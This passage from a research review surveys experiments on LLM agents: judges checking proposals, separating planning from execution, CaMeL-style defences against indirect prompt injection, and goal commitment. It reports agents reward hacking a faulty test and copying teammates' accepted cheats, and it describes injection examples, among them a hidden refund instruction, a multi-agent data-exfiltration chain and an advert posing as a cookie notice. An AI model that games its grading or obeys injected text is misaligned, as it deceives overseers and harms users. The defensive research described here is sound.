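The evidence that stronger models favour their own errors is more mixed. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for competition problems. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been hard for any judge to spot. A designer who compares how well a model judges its own work and another model's can easily confuse favouritism with a difference in difficulty, which is why the statistical correction in the medical study matters.

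Pandit and colleagues also found support for the old idea that checking is easier than solving. All three models usually got a larger share of steps right when judging them than when writing them. But the weaker judges in the study marked nearly every step as correct.

### Judges from other developers

One remedy for a model that tends to repeat its own mistakes is to ask a different model. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this on seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 candidate answers to each question. Four models from different developers then each solved the question once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work, and their most common answer determined which candidate to select.

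On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the panel selected a correct answer 17 times. Taking the most common of Qwen's own answers gave 11 correct answers, and asking a single model to score the candidates gave 9. No selection method could have scored above 17, because the other problems had no correct candidate. The panel also did better on 674 olympiad problems, scoring 72.6% against 65.4% for Qwen's most common answer. On graduate-level science questions, the difference was 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

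Agreement between models is useful when their wrong answers differ, because only the correct answer then collects many votes. It fails when they share a misconception. Liu calculates how often all *M* models will agree on the same wrong answer:

shared-error floor = *s*ᴹ × E[(1 − *p*)ᴹ]

Here *p* is the probability that a model answers a given question correctly, *s* is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer, and E means the average over all questions. If four models all get the same fifth of the questions wrong and always get the rest right, they will agree on a wrong answer about 1% of the time when *s* is 0.5 and about 13% when *s* is 0.9. The measured rate of such agreement was zero on the AIME problems, 3.0% on the science questions and 14.3% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

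A jury works better for questions with one right answer than for an agent's actions. In the duplicate-charge case, jurors could split between cancelling B and refunding A, although either is right. An outdated record could also mislead all the jurors in the same way.

Reviewing a document is closer to an agent's work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the documents. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

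This is weak evidence for using a different model. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone found 76 errors, almost as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

The study's records also have serious gaps. Song could not check the same-model reviews against raw model output, because the files did not contain any. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song excluded that run. A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The program compared words in the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted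 the errors those reviews found.

The judge's quality can matter more than whether it is a different model. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) used four models to find faulty or missing steps in records of people doing simulated household tasks. One model judged each sequence, and the same model or another revised it. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 found between 84% and 89% of the problems whichever model made the revisions, while DeepSeek-R1 found only 62% to 68%. But people had produced the original sequences, so the experiment does not test whether a model overlooks mistakes in its own initial proposals.

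### The same model with better evidence

The strongest available model has no stronger model to judge its work, so *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a model can get by checking its own work against the source files. The model made ten attempts at each task. The tasks were office and coding work such as writing reports, editing spreadsheets and fixing software.

Suppose a task asks for a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts use a draft report and give 100 million, and a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. All three give the figure in dollars. One part of VeriHarness examines the disagreement, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and supports 120 million. Another part, working in a separate context, looks for errors in what the attempts agree on and finds that the currency should be euros. A third call combines the evidence, chooses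 the best attempt and corrects it.

Both kinds of check are necessary because agreement between attempts is an unreliable sign of correctness. On one set of professional tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

The table gives average scores over five sets of tasks. Each model acted as both proposer and judge.

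| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Judge reads the ten attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge can also search the files and run code | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness chooses an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness chooses and revises | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best possible choice of attempt | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Every method that chose between attempts had the same ten to choose from, so having more proposals cannot explain the differences between these methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to several things the judge had and the proposer lacked: competing answers to compare, a narrower job, evidence from targeted searches, and a library of checks that had proved useful before. The judge uses the same model as the proposer, but it also had some extra human knowledge because people wrote the library for the main experiment.

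The method still has trouble catching mistakes that the attempts share. When all ten attempts gave the same answer, VeriHarness's choice scored only 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points when they differed. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct figure from an earlier step, but the mistake came later. Libraries that the model built from graded failures did better than the human-written one on new tasks. They included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the existing answers.

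### Rejected work that other agents can still read

A judge can correctly reject a bad proposal and still leave it where other agents will copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

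OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of these cheats as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) went on to cheat. Rejecting a cheat led to less cheating than accepting it, but did not undo the effect of seeing it. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

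Other agents may have copied the cheat because the record contained code that would pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. A strict reviewer could still block most of the copies, so the spread need not corrupt the final product. But the reviewer would face many more bad proposals, any of which it might wrongly accept.

This complicates the common practice of keeping failed attempts in a prompt. In the Blocksworld loop, rejected plans did not reach the goal, so they were useful examples of what to avoid. A rejected cheat, however, shows how to score well on the test. Suppose a shop scores its support agents on how many complaints they close, and one agent tries to close a complaint about a duplicate charge without fixing the charge. A judge could block the attempt, but some agents who read about it in a shared log may try the same thing.

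Explicit warnings worked better than rejection labels. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then still cheated after one warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

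### Judges that reject correct work

The faulty test was itself a judge that rejected correct code. When agents saw six honest teammates fail it, 14% of agents cheated, even though they had seen no cheating. None cheated when the record was empty.

Language models can also be too strict as judges. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that repeatedly rejected answers that already met the goal and so turned a successful run into a failure. They also tested supervision on a small search agent that answered questions from Wikipedia. Adding a model that reviewed each answer before the agent finished lowered the average score from 42.7 to about 41.6 and made the runs longer.

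The damage was greater in a team of five agents. When the supervising model had to intervene every time one agent passed work to another, either by adding advice or by sending the work back, the score fell by 7.14 points and the team took 24.1 turns per task instead of 9.2. In the shop, a delay like this might let charge B settle before the agent could cancel it.

Shen and colleagues got better results after training the supervising model on whether its interventions improved the final result. With the trained supervisor, the same team scored 5.34 points higher than it did without supervision. Training also made the single agent's reviewer useful, raising the average score to about 44.9.

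Designers often have to choose between missing errors and rejecting good steps. In Hariharan and colleagues' household tasks, DeepSeek-R1 almost never flagged a valid step but missed about a third of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini found up to 90% of them, but when it found that many, one in five of its objections was wrong. In one task, a judge wrongly told the agent not to pick up a second plate when the goal was to set a dinner table.

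### Sorting out the gains

There is little evidence that a fresh context alone improves a model's judgment. In Song's data, a model scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session and 27.1% when it did so in the original conversation, a difference that was not significant. The score combines errors found with false alarms avoided. The medical models also judged in fresh contexts and still accepted most of their errors. A new context is more useful for keeping bad behavior from carrying over to later problems. After Vaid's agents had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

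More computation helps if the judge uses it to examine the proposal more closely. When Pandit and colleagues let the open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer about each mathematical solution, its score for telling right steps from wrong ones rose from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by a smaller model barely changed the result. Voting cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time, but it did add about five percentage points in Blocksworld, where the judge already had a good procedure and some of its errors were probably slips that varied from one critique to the next.

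A second model helps only if it is good enough at the task and its mistakes differ from the first model's on the cases that matter. Liu found that four models with different errors beat 32 answers from a single model, so the benefit did not come only from asking more often.

Outside evidence has the broadest support, because it can correct an error that every model shares. But in the VeriHarness experiments, a judge that could search the files but had no particular procedure achieved only about half of the gain from choosing between attempts. The rest came from telling the judge which claims to test and how, which also made self-criticism work in Blocksworld.

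## Experiments on separating planning from execution

A judge can also examine a whole plan before the agent acts on any of it, if a planner writes out the steps in advance and a separate executor carries them out. The plan is then a proposal, and the judge can be code, a person or another model. A ReAct agent has no such plan to examine, because it chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last one.

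### Four agents and one measure of validity

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oracle, compared four agents that used the same models. The first was plain ReAct. The second wrote a plan before it started but could ignore it. The third gave the plan to the executor as an instruction. The fourth did the same, but only after a verifier (another model call) had checked the plan.

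The verifier checked each plan for tools that did not exist, missing or malformed arguments, values that no earlier step would supply, unmet preconditions, and conflicts with the known state of the system. If it found a fault, it identified the earliest bad step and the planner tried again, up to a limit of five plans on the first two benchmarks below. The executor made no tool calls until this process ended. If no plan had passed by then, the executor went ahead without an approved plan.

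Most tests of agents score only the end result, which can hide mistakes along the way. Suppose an agent has to delete a contact. It supplies the contact's phone number where the tool requires an internal identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact, so the run succeeds despite the invalid first step.

Rezaeian and colleagues therefore also measured how many runs were fully valid, meaning that every tool call was executable. For each call, the tool had to exist, the arguments had to fit, any value the call referred to had to be available, the preconditions had to hold, and the test environment had to accept the result. Ordinary code checked this by replaying the calls.

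The experiments used three benchmarks. BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) tests sequences of function calls, and ToolSandbox adds a simulated user and tools whose effects persist. τ³-bench supplied 164 airline and retail customer-service tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, with success first and fully valid runs second.

| Agent | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Airline and retail |
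|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61% / 69% | 59% / 74% | 43% / 95% |
| Plan prompted | 78% / 78% | 61% / 82% | 46% / 94% |
| Plan imposed | 94% / 47% | 69% / 48% | 51% / 93% |
| Plan imposed after checking | 94% / 94% | 63% / 94% | 46% / 93% |

On BFCL, making the agent follow an unchecked plan raised success from 61% to 94%, but more than half of the runs contained an invalid call. Checking the plan first kept the success rate the same and doubled the share of fully valid runs.

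An agent can combine high success with so many invalid calls because it often recovers. If *q* is the share of fully valid runs, *s* is their success rate and *r* is the success rate of the other runs, then

success = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*

With the unchecked plan, *r* was 0.88, so about half of GPT-5.4's successes on BFCL came after an invalid call. The weaker model Llama-4 Maverick had only 10 fully valid runs out of 200 with an unchecked plan. All 10 succeeded, but so did 138 of the other 190.

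Whether this matters depends on how much harm a failed call does. A support agent that tries to refund pending charge B before cancelling it may do no harm, but it relies on the payment system to reject the forbidden request. A run can also be wrong even when every call is valid, for example if the agent cancels B and then refunds A.

### Where checking brought no clear gain

On ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 succeeded slightly less often with a checked plan (63%) than with an unchecked one (69%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But 94% of runs were fully valid with the checked plan, compared with 48% with the unchecked one, so the choice between the two agents depends on how much harm an invalid call would do.

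In the airline and retail tasks, checking did not clearly improve either measure. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve its validity, since it made no invalid call in 95% of its runs even with plain ReAct. The other models had plenty of room, but their share of fully valid runs was no higher with a checked plan. It was 84% with ReAct and 81% with a checked plan for GPT-4.1, and 52% and 51% for Llama-4 Maverick.

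Rezaeian and colleagues conjecture that the plans became outdated. Much of what a BFCL task requires is known at the start, while a customer can reveal something halfway through a conversation that makes the plan obsolete. For example, a verifier might approve "cancel B", but B could settle while the agent waits for the customer to reply. They present this as an explanation to test, and their experiment did not isolate it. If the explanation is right, an agent with a checked plan also needs a way to decide when to abandon the plan.

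A second experiment on the same 164 tasks used GPT-5.4 as planner and executor and gave every version of the agent the same initial plan. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier and up to five plans allowed, the share of fully valid runs rose by 0.6 percentage points (uncertainty range −1.8 to 3.0), and success did not change. With GPT-4.1 as the verifier, success fell by 8.5 points.

In another version, the program sent the executor a message that its plan had been accepted, although nothing had checked the plan. Success fell by 7.3 points. The executor may have relied more on the plan because of this message, which would make a careless check worse than none, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

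The extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and time needed for checking varied a lot. In the main comparison on the airline and retail tasks, GPT-5.4 used about 86,000 tokens and 57 seconds per task as plain ReAct, 95,000 tokens and 68 seconds with an unchecked plan, and 98,000 tokens and 83 seconds with a checked one. In the second experiment, the five-plan GPT-5.4 verifier added about 41,000 tokens and nearly three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues do not give separate token and time figures for BFCL and ToolSandbox, where checking helped most.

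### Rehearsing a plan

A planner can also simulate its steps before execution, much as the Soar agent simulated a refund in a substate. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) had a language model predict what each tool would return. The planner used these predictions to revise its plan, and the agent then ran the chosen plan on the real tools without revising it again.

The experiment used 24 tasks that required tools from several services. With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, 78% of plain ReAct's tool calls worked, compared with 100% of the rehearsed agents' calls. But when another model scored how well the agents fulfilled the tasks, ReAct got 46.8 and the rehearsed agents got between 31.4 and 38.5, depending on the version. ReAct could learn from its failed calls, while the rehearsed agents could not correct a plan that ran without errors but left out something the user wanted.

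### Do agents follow the plans they write?

In the Oracle study, even an imposed plan was only text in the executor's prompt, so the executor could depart from it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. A model wrote a plan and passed it to an ordinary ReAct loop running on the same model. A program then checked whether the planned steps appeared in the run's log in the right order, allowing extra actions in between.

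They tested three models on four benchmarks. The table gives the range across models.

| Benchmark | Task | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Actions on websites | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Tasks on working copies of websites | 42–68% |

Agents kept to longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

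The measure is rough. On a sample of 100 runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan. Still, a person who approves an agent's written plan shouldn't assume that the agent will carry out those steps.

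Oota and colleagues then had code enforce the structure of the plan. One executor followed a fixed plan to the end. A sequential one revised the remaining steps after each result, and a hierarchical one handed subgoals to separate workers. A fourth, called "search", carried out several plans and let a judge pick the best outcome.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success in ALFWorld rose from 48% with the plan in the prompt to 92% with the search executor. Much of that gain may come from having several attempts at the task. The hierarchical executor, which did not run competing plans, still reached 84%. The sequential executor reached 63% and the fixed plan 56%. On SWE-bench Verified, the hierarchical executor did best, raising success from 36% to 44%.

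Strict enforcement could also lower success rates. On WebArena, DeepSeek succeeded 47% of the time with the plan in its prompt but 37% when code made it follow a fixed plan. Like the airline and retail results, this suggests that an agent needs to be able to change its plan when it cannot foresee what it will find.

It was also hard to predict which plans would work. Another model rated the quality of the ALFWorld plans, and its ratings had almost no relation to success (the correlation never exceeded 0.18). Oota and colleagues also let the agents choose their own executor, but on most of the benchmarks these choices did worse on average than the best single executor, so the enforcement helped more than letting the agents choose.

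### Mixed pairs and plan formats

Separating planning from execution allows a different model to do each. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of three models as planner and executor. They used 158 WebArena tasks that an agent without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts (five with each of five models). The planner saw the task and the first screen and wrote a single plan. The executor then had five attempts at each task.

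When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the plan as a numbered list and carried it out itself, it solved 9 of the 158 tasks at least once. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the list instead, Gemini solved 17 tasks, the most of any pair, but succeeded in only 47% of its attempts at them. When Gemini followed its own plans written as a short narrative, it solved 12 tasks and succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. Over all attempts at all 158 tasks, the mixed pair succeeded about 5.0% of the time, compared with about 5.5% for Gemini with its own narrative plans.

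The best format depended on the executor. GPT-4.1-mini solved the same number of tasks with its own lists as with its own narratives, but it succeeded in 42% of attempts at those tasks with lists and 75% with narratives. Qwen2.5-VL did better with a checklist of requirements than with a list of steps. These differences come from a handful of tasks, so they are a better reason to test several formats than to choose one.

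Together, the configurations solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues give planning too much credit by attributing every success to it on the grounds that the original agent had never solved these tasks. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task would fail 25 times in a row about 60% of the time, so some of the successes may have come from making hundreds of further attempts.

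### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The planners so far could read anything relevant to the task, which is dangerous if some of it comes from an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a complaint about a duplicate charge might contain a line telling the agent to refund every order from the past month.

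Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to stop text in emails and web pages from controlling an agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the emails or web pages that the program will read. A second, quarantined model reads them but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an order number. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

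Suppose an employee tells the support agent to deal with the latest complaint. The privileged model might write:

```
email = read_email("latest complaint")
order = extract("Which order number is given?", email)
charge = find_pending_duplicate(order)
if charge:
    cancel(charge)
```

The hidden instruction cannot add a refund, because the program contains no refund. It could still make the quarantined model return another customer's order number, and the program would then cancel the wrong charge. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against rules. The shop could add a rule that forbids the agent to cancel a charge if the order number came from an email and the order does not belong to the sender.

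Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office, banking, chat and travel software and 35 attacker goals. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL was much more secure on this benchmark than defences that filter the available tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after that text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

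Their own experiments used a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The experiments left out the rules on labels, so the reduction comes only from fixing the program in advance.

The remaining attacks exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, an agent retrieved job applications from a database in which an attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent put a summary of the data into its message to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as trusted. That planner wrote a program that emailed the applications to the attacker. Although each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, untrusted text had reached the third agent's planner as an instruction.

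Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into an instruction and data. The next planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

CaMeL's main drawback is that its planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so programmers have to describe every tool's output format in advance. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points.

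Writing the whole program first lets other software check it. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a form that the model checker nuXmv can explore before any tool runs. If nuXmv finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path and the planner tries to repair the program. This check can enforce requirements that a gate cannot, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs.

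Classical architectures offer little precedent for this defence because they mostly did not check whether their inputs were true. Soar's rules match whatever facts are in working memory, and a belief-desire-intention agent checks new information for consistency rather than truth. TacAir-Soar's request for an authentication code was an exception. But a false sensor reading could not easily give a classical agent a new plan, since its plans and data had different forms. In a language model's prompt, instructions and data are both text, so CaMeL has to add a separation between them.

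### Agents that work from a screen

Planning without seeing the results of actions is harder for an agent that clicks and types on a computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on the AgentDojo benchmark.

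The design was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 57% at least once in five attempts and 28% on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is fairer for an agent that has to get a task right the first time.

An attacker can also exploit the program's branches. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already contained a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The attacker misled the agent into taking the wrong branch without adding any step to the program.

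*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a small program for each step instead of planning the whole task blind. The planner sees the current screen with the untrusted parts masked. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a product's description field, the program might type the review into "Description". An isolated model reads the review, and the system inserts the review's text only after another model has located the field on the masked screen. If the review contains an instruction to use the title field instead, the system copies that instruction as text and doesn't follow it.

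Across 400 WebArena tasks and three models, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.6% of the time, close to the 55.1% of an unprotected agent. The adapted CaMeL succeeded 13.2% of the time, but the comparison gives Secure-CUA an advantage because the CaMeL version always used the older GPT-5 as its planner. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent and used 10% more tokens.

These tests did not include attacks. The claim that the design is secure depends on a proof, which assumes that the system masks everything an attacker can control. People wrote the masking rules by hand for each website. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a similar agent. Its planner can ask questions about the hidden parts of the screen, but it receives the answers as variables it cannot read. The agent can use those variables freely only in harmless actions such as scrolling.

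### Whether stronger models still need the separation

A common objection is that this structure compensates for weaknesses that better models won't have. We can test this with the Oracle study, which ran the same agents on three models of different strength. The table shows how many percentage points a checked plan added to the success rate of plain ReAct.

| Benchmark | Llama-4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
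|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | +52 | +44 | +33 |
| ToolSandbox | +23 | +13 | +4 |
| Airline and retail | −4 | −1 | +3 |

On the first two benchmarks, the gain was smaller for stronger models, and on ToolSandbox it had almost disappeared by GPT-5.4. The small differences in the last row could be chance. However, checking still raised the share of fully valid ToolSandbox runs by 20 points for GPT-5.4, compared with about 30 for Llama-4 Maverick. Without a checked plan, GPT-5.4 finished nearly as many tasks but made more invalid calls.

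Rehearsing plans helped a weaker model but lowered the scores of a stronger one. With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, five of Ganapavarapu and Patel's six rehearsed agents scored higher overall than ReAct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all six scored lower, between 36.0 and 52.1 against ReAct's 56.6. Claude could make good use of the freedom to explore in a plain loop, where it made about 30 tool calls per task, compared with between one and eight in the rehearsed versions.

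By contrast, protection against hidden instructions lowers performance less as models improve, because a better planner can foresee more of what its program will encounter. On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, by an average of 13.4 points, compared with 21.6 across all five models.

The measured benefit also falls, because some models resist most of the benchmark's attacks without protection. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in large-scale tests where attackers adapted to the model, at least some attacks succeeded against every leading model covered. A strong model that resists every known attack may still fail against a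 new one, but CaMeL's planner cannot obey injected instructions because it never reads them.

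## Experiments on commitment, reconsideration and recovery

A checked plan helps only if the agent keeps to it while it is right and changes it when it is not. LLM agents can fail at this in three ways. In goal abandonment, the agent stops pursuing a goal that is still valid. For example, a support agent starts fixing a duplicate charge, begins discussing delivery times and never returns to the charge. In premature commitment, the agent adopts one reading of the task before looking at the evidence. For example, it assumes that charge B has already settled. In intent drift, the user changes the request but the old version still influences the agent. For example, a customer who asked for a refund and then chose store credit gets both.

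### Abandoning a goal

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent built to study goal abandonment. Its language model can only file proposals of fixed types, such as goals, hypotheses and actions. Ordinary code, called the Executive, maintains all the agent's beliefs and makes every state change, so nothing changes if the model merely announces that it has reached a goal. The agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. To test the hypothesis that clicking a square opens a door, for example, the model must record that prediction before clicking. The Executive then compares the prediction with what happens and accepts the claim only if they match.

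The Executive also stores a plan, which the agent consults when it acts. Arjmandi removed this stored commitment and left the rest of the agent unchanged. To measure abandonment in runs without a stored plan, the program worked out the plan that the full system would have stored, but did not show it to the model. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor acted on the planned target.

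With the stored plan, the abandonment score was 0. Without it, the score was 1, meaning the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step, over as many as 394 steps in one run. The experiment had only three runs per condition, all on one game. The score could be computed for only two of the three runs without the stored plan, because the third produced nothing from which to build a plan.

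The jump from 0 to 1 is less surprising than it looks, because the agent without the store never saw the plan it was scored against. The prompt did repeat the agent's active goals and the objects they concerned every turn. The experiment therefore shows that repeating the goals was not enough to make this model choose the actions in the code's plan, but it does not show that the plan was good. None of the 52 runs in the wider study completed a level, with or without the store, so the study demonstrates a mechanism but no gain in performance.

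The beliefs could still be wrong when code maintained them. An early bug credited clicks to the wrong object 96 times in a single run, and the errors looked like drift by the model until Arjmandi traced them to the bug.

Better evidence of a performance gain comes from supervising an agent during its run. Shen and colleagues studied search agents that kept looking up the same film after finding the fact they needed. Their supervising model, which could interrupt at any step, raised scores by an average of 1.84 points over seven sets of questions before it was trained. After training, it raised them by 6.66 points with about one interruption per task, and by 17.11 points when it interrupted as often as possible. The supervisor adds computation as well as a reminder of the goal, so the gain does not come from commitment alone.

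### Settling on one reading too early

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of commitment in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. They ran Llama-3.1-70B as a ReAct agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for facts. At each step, they measured how similar the hidden states were across the ten runs.

When hidden states at step 4 were more similar across runs of the same question, the number of steps the agent went on to take varied less (a correlation of −0.35). This relationship was absent at steps 1 and 2, which suggests that the runs settled around the third or fourth step. But overlap in the retrieved text explains much of the correlation, because runs that retrieve the same articles tend to have similar hidden states and similar lengths. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, the correlation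 was no longer significant. The correlation was also strong on easy questions (−0.57) but absent on hard ones (−0.02).

The agent settled early on wrong answers as well as right ones. The average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions it usually answered correctly and 0.932 on 21 questions where it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. A monitor based on this measure could show an overseer that the agent has settled on an answer, but the overseer would still have to check whether the answer is correct.

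The study also does not show that any run settled *too* early. That would require giving the agent evidence against its first reading and observing whether it changed course, which Mehta and Datta did not do. They did tell the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its runs then varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but accuracy did not improve. The reduction compared with the ordinary agent was 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

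### Keeping to a request the user has changed

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures intent drift using tasks that a program or another model can grade, including coding, mathematics and database queries. It turns each task into a conversation in which a simulated user adds requests, replaces some and withdraws others. The test includes a withdrawn request only if obeying that request would change the grade.

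One experiment tested eight models on 125 tasks. When the user gave the final request in one message, the models got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right. In the conversations with the most changes, they got 18% to 26% fully right.

Long conversations can lower a model's performance even when the request doesn't change, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B. The user stated the whole request at the start and then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while conversations of the same length with changing requests scored 0.469. In school mathematics, however, the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 with an unchanged request, a drop they attribute to premature commitment.

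Their attempted repair, StateForge, uses a language model to keep a list of requests that are still active. When the user withdraws a request, StateForge also removes the conclusions that depended on it. Soar does something similar with temporary facts, but it determines dependencies from the conditions of its rules, whereas StateForge relies on a model to judge them. The table shows average scores on conversations of medium difficulty.

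| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final request in one message | 0.778 |
| Conversation with changing requests | 0.367 |
| The same, with rolling summaries | 0.354 |
| The same, with older messages compacted | 0.392 |
| The same, with StateForge | 0.467 |
| The same, with the exact final request supplied | 0.549 |

The summaries probably did little because a summary can preserve both the old value and the new one. StateForge's advantage may not come from its list of active requests. In a separate run, StateForge scored 0.428, while a plain recap with the same number of model calls and token budget scored 0.441. The difference is well within chance, so a simple recap may work equally well. Even when the agent was given the exact final request, it scored far below its single-message score, which means that the old conversation still interfered.

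In a test with live tools, the agent scored 0.697 when it had the request from the start and 0.594 when the request changed during the task. It scored 0.720 when the simulated user restated the final request before the end. The share of tasks completed perfectly was 19% in all three cases, so the restatement improved only partial credit. Still, a support agent could easily ask the customer to confirm the final request before issuing a refund.

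The remedies for abandonment and intent drift can work against each other. A stored goal keeps an agent on task, but if the scaffold fails to update it when the customer chooses store credit, the agent will pursue the refund more reliably than it would without a stored goal. This is why Rao and Georgeff's open-minded commitment ends when the outcome is no longer a goal.

### Repairs that depend on the type of failure

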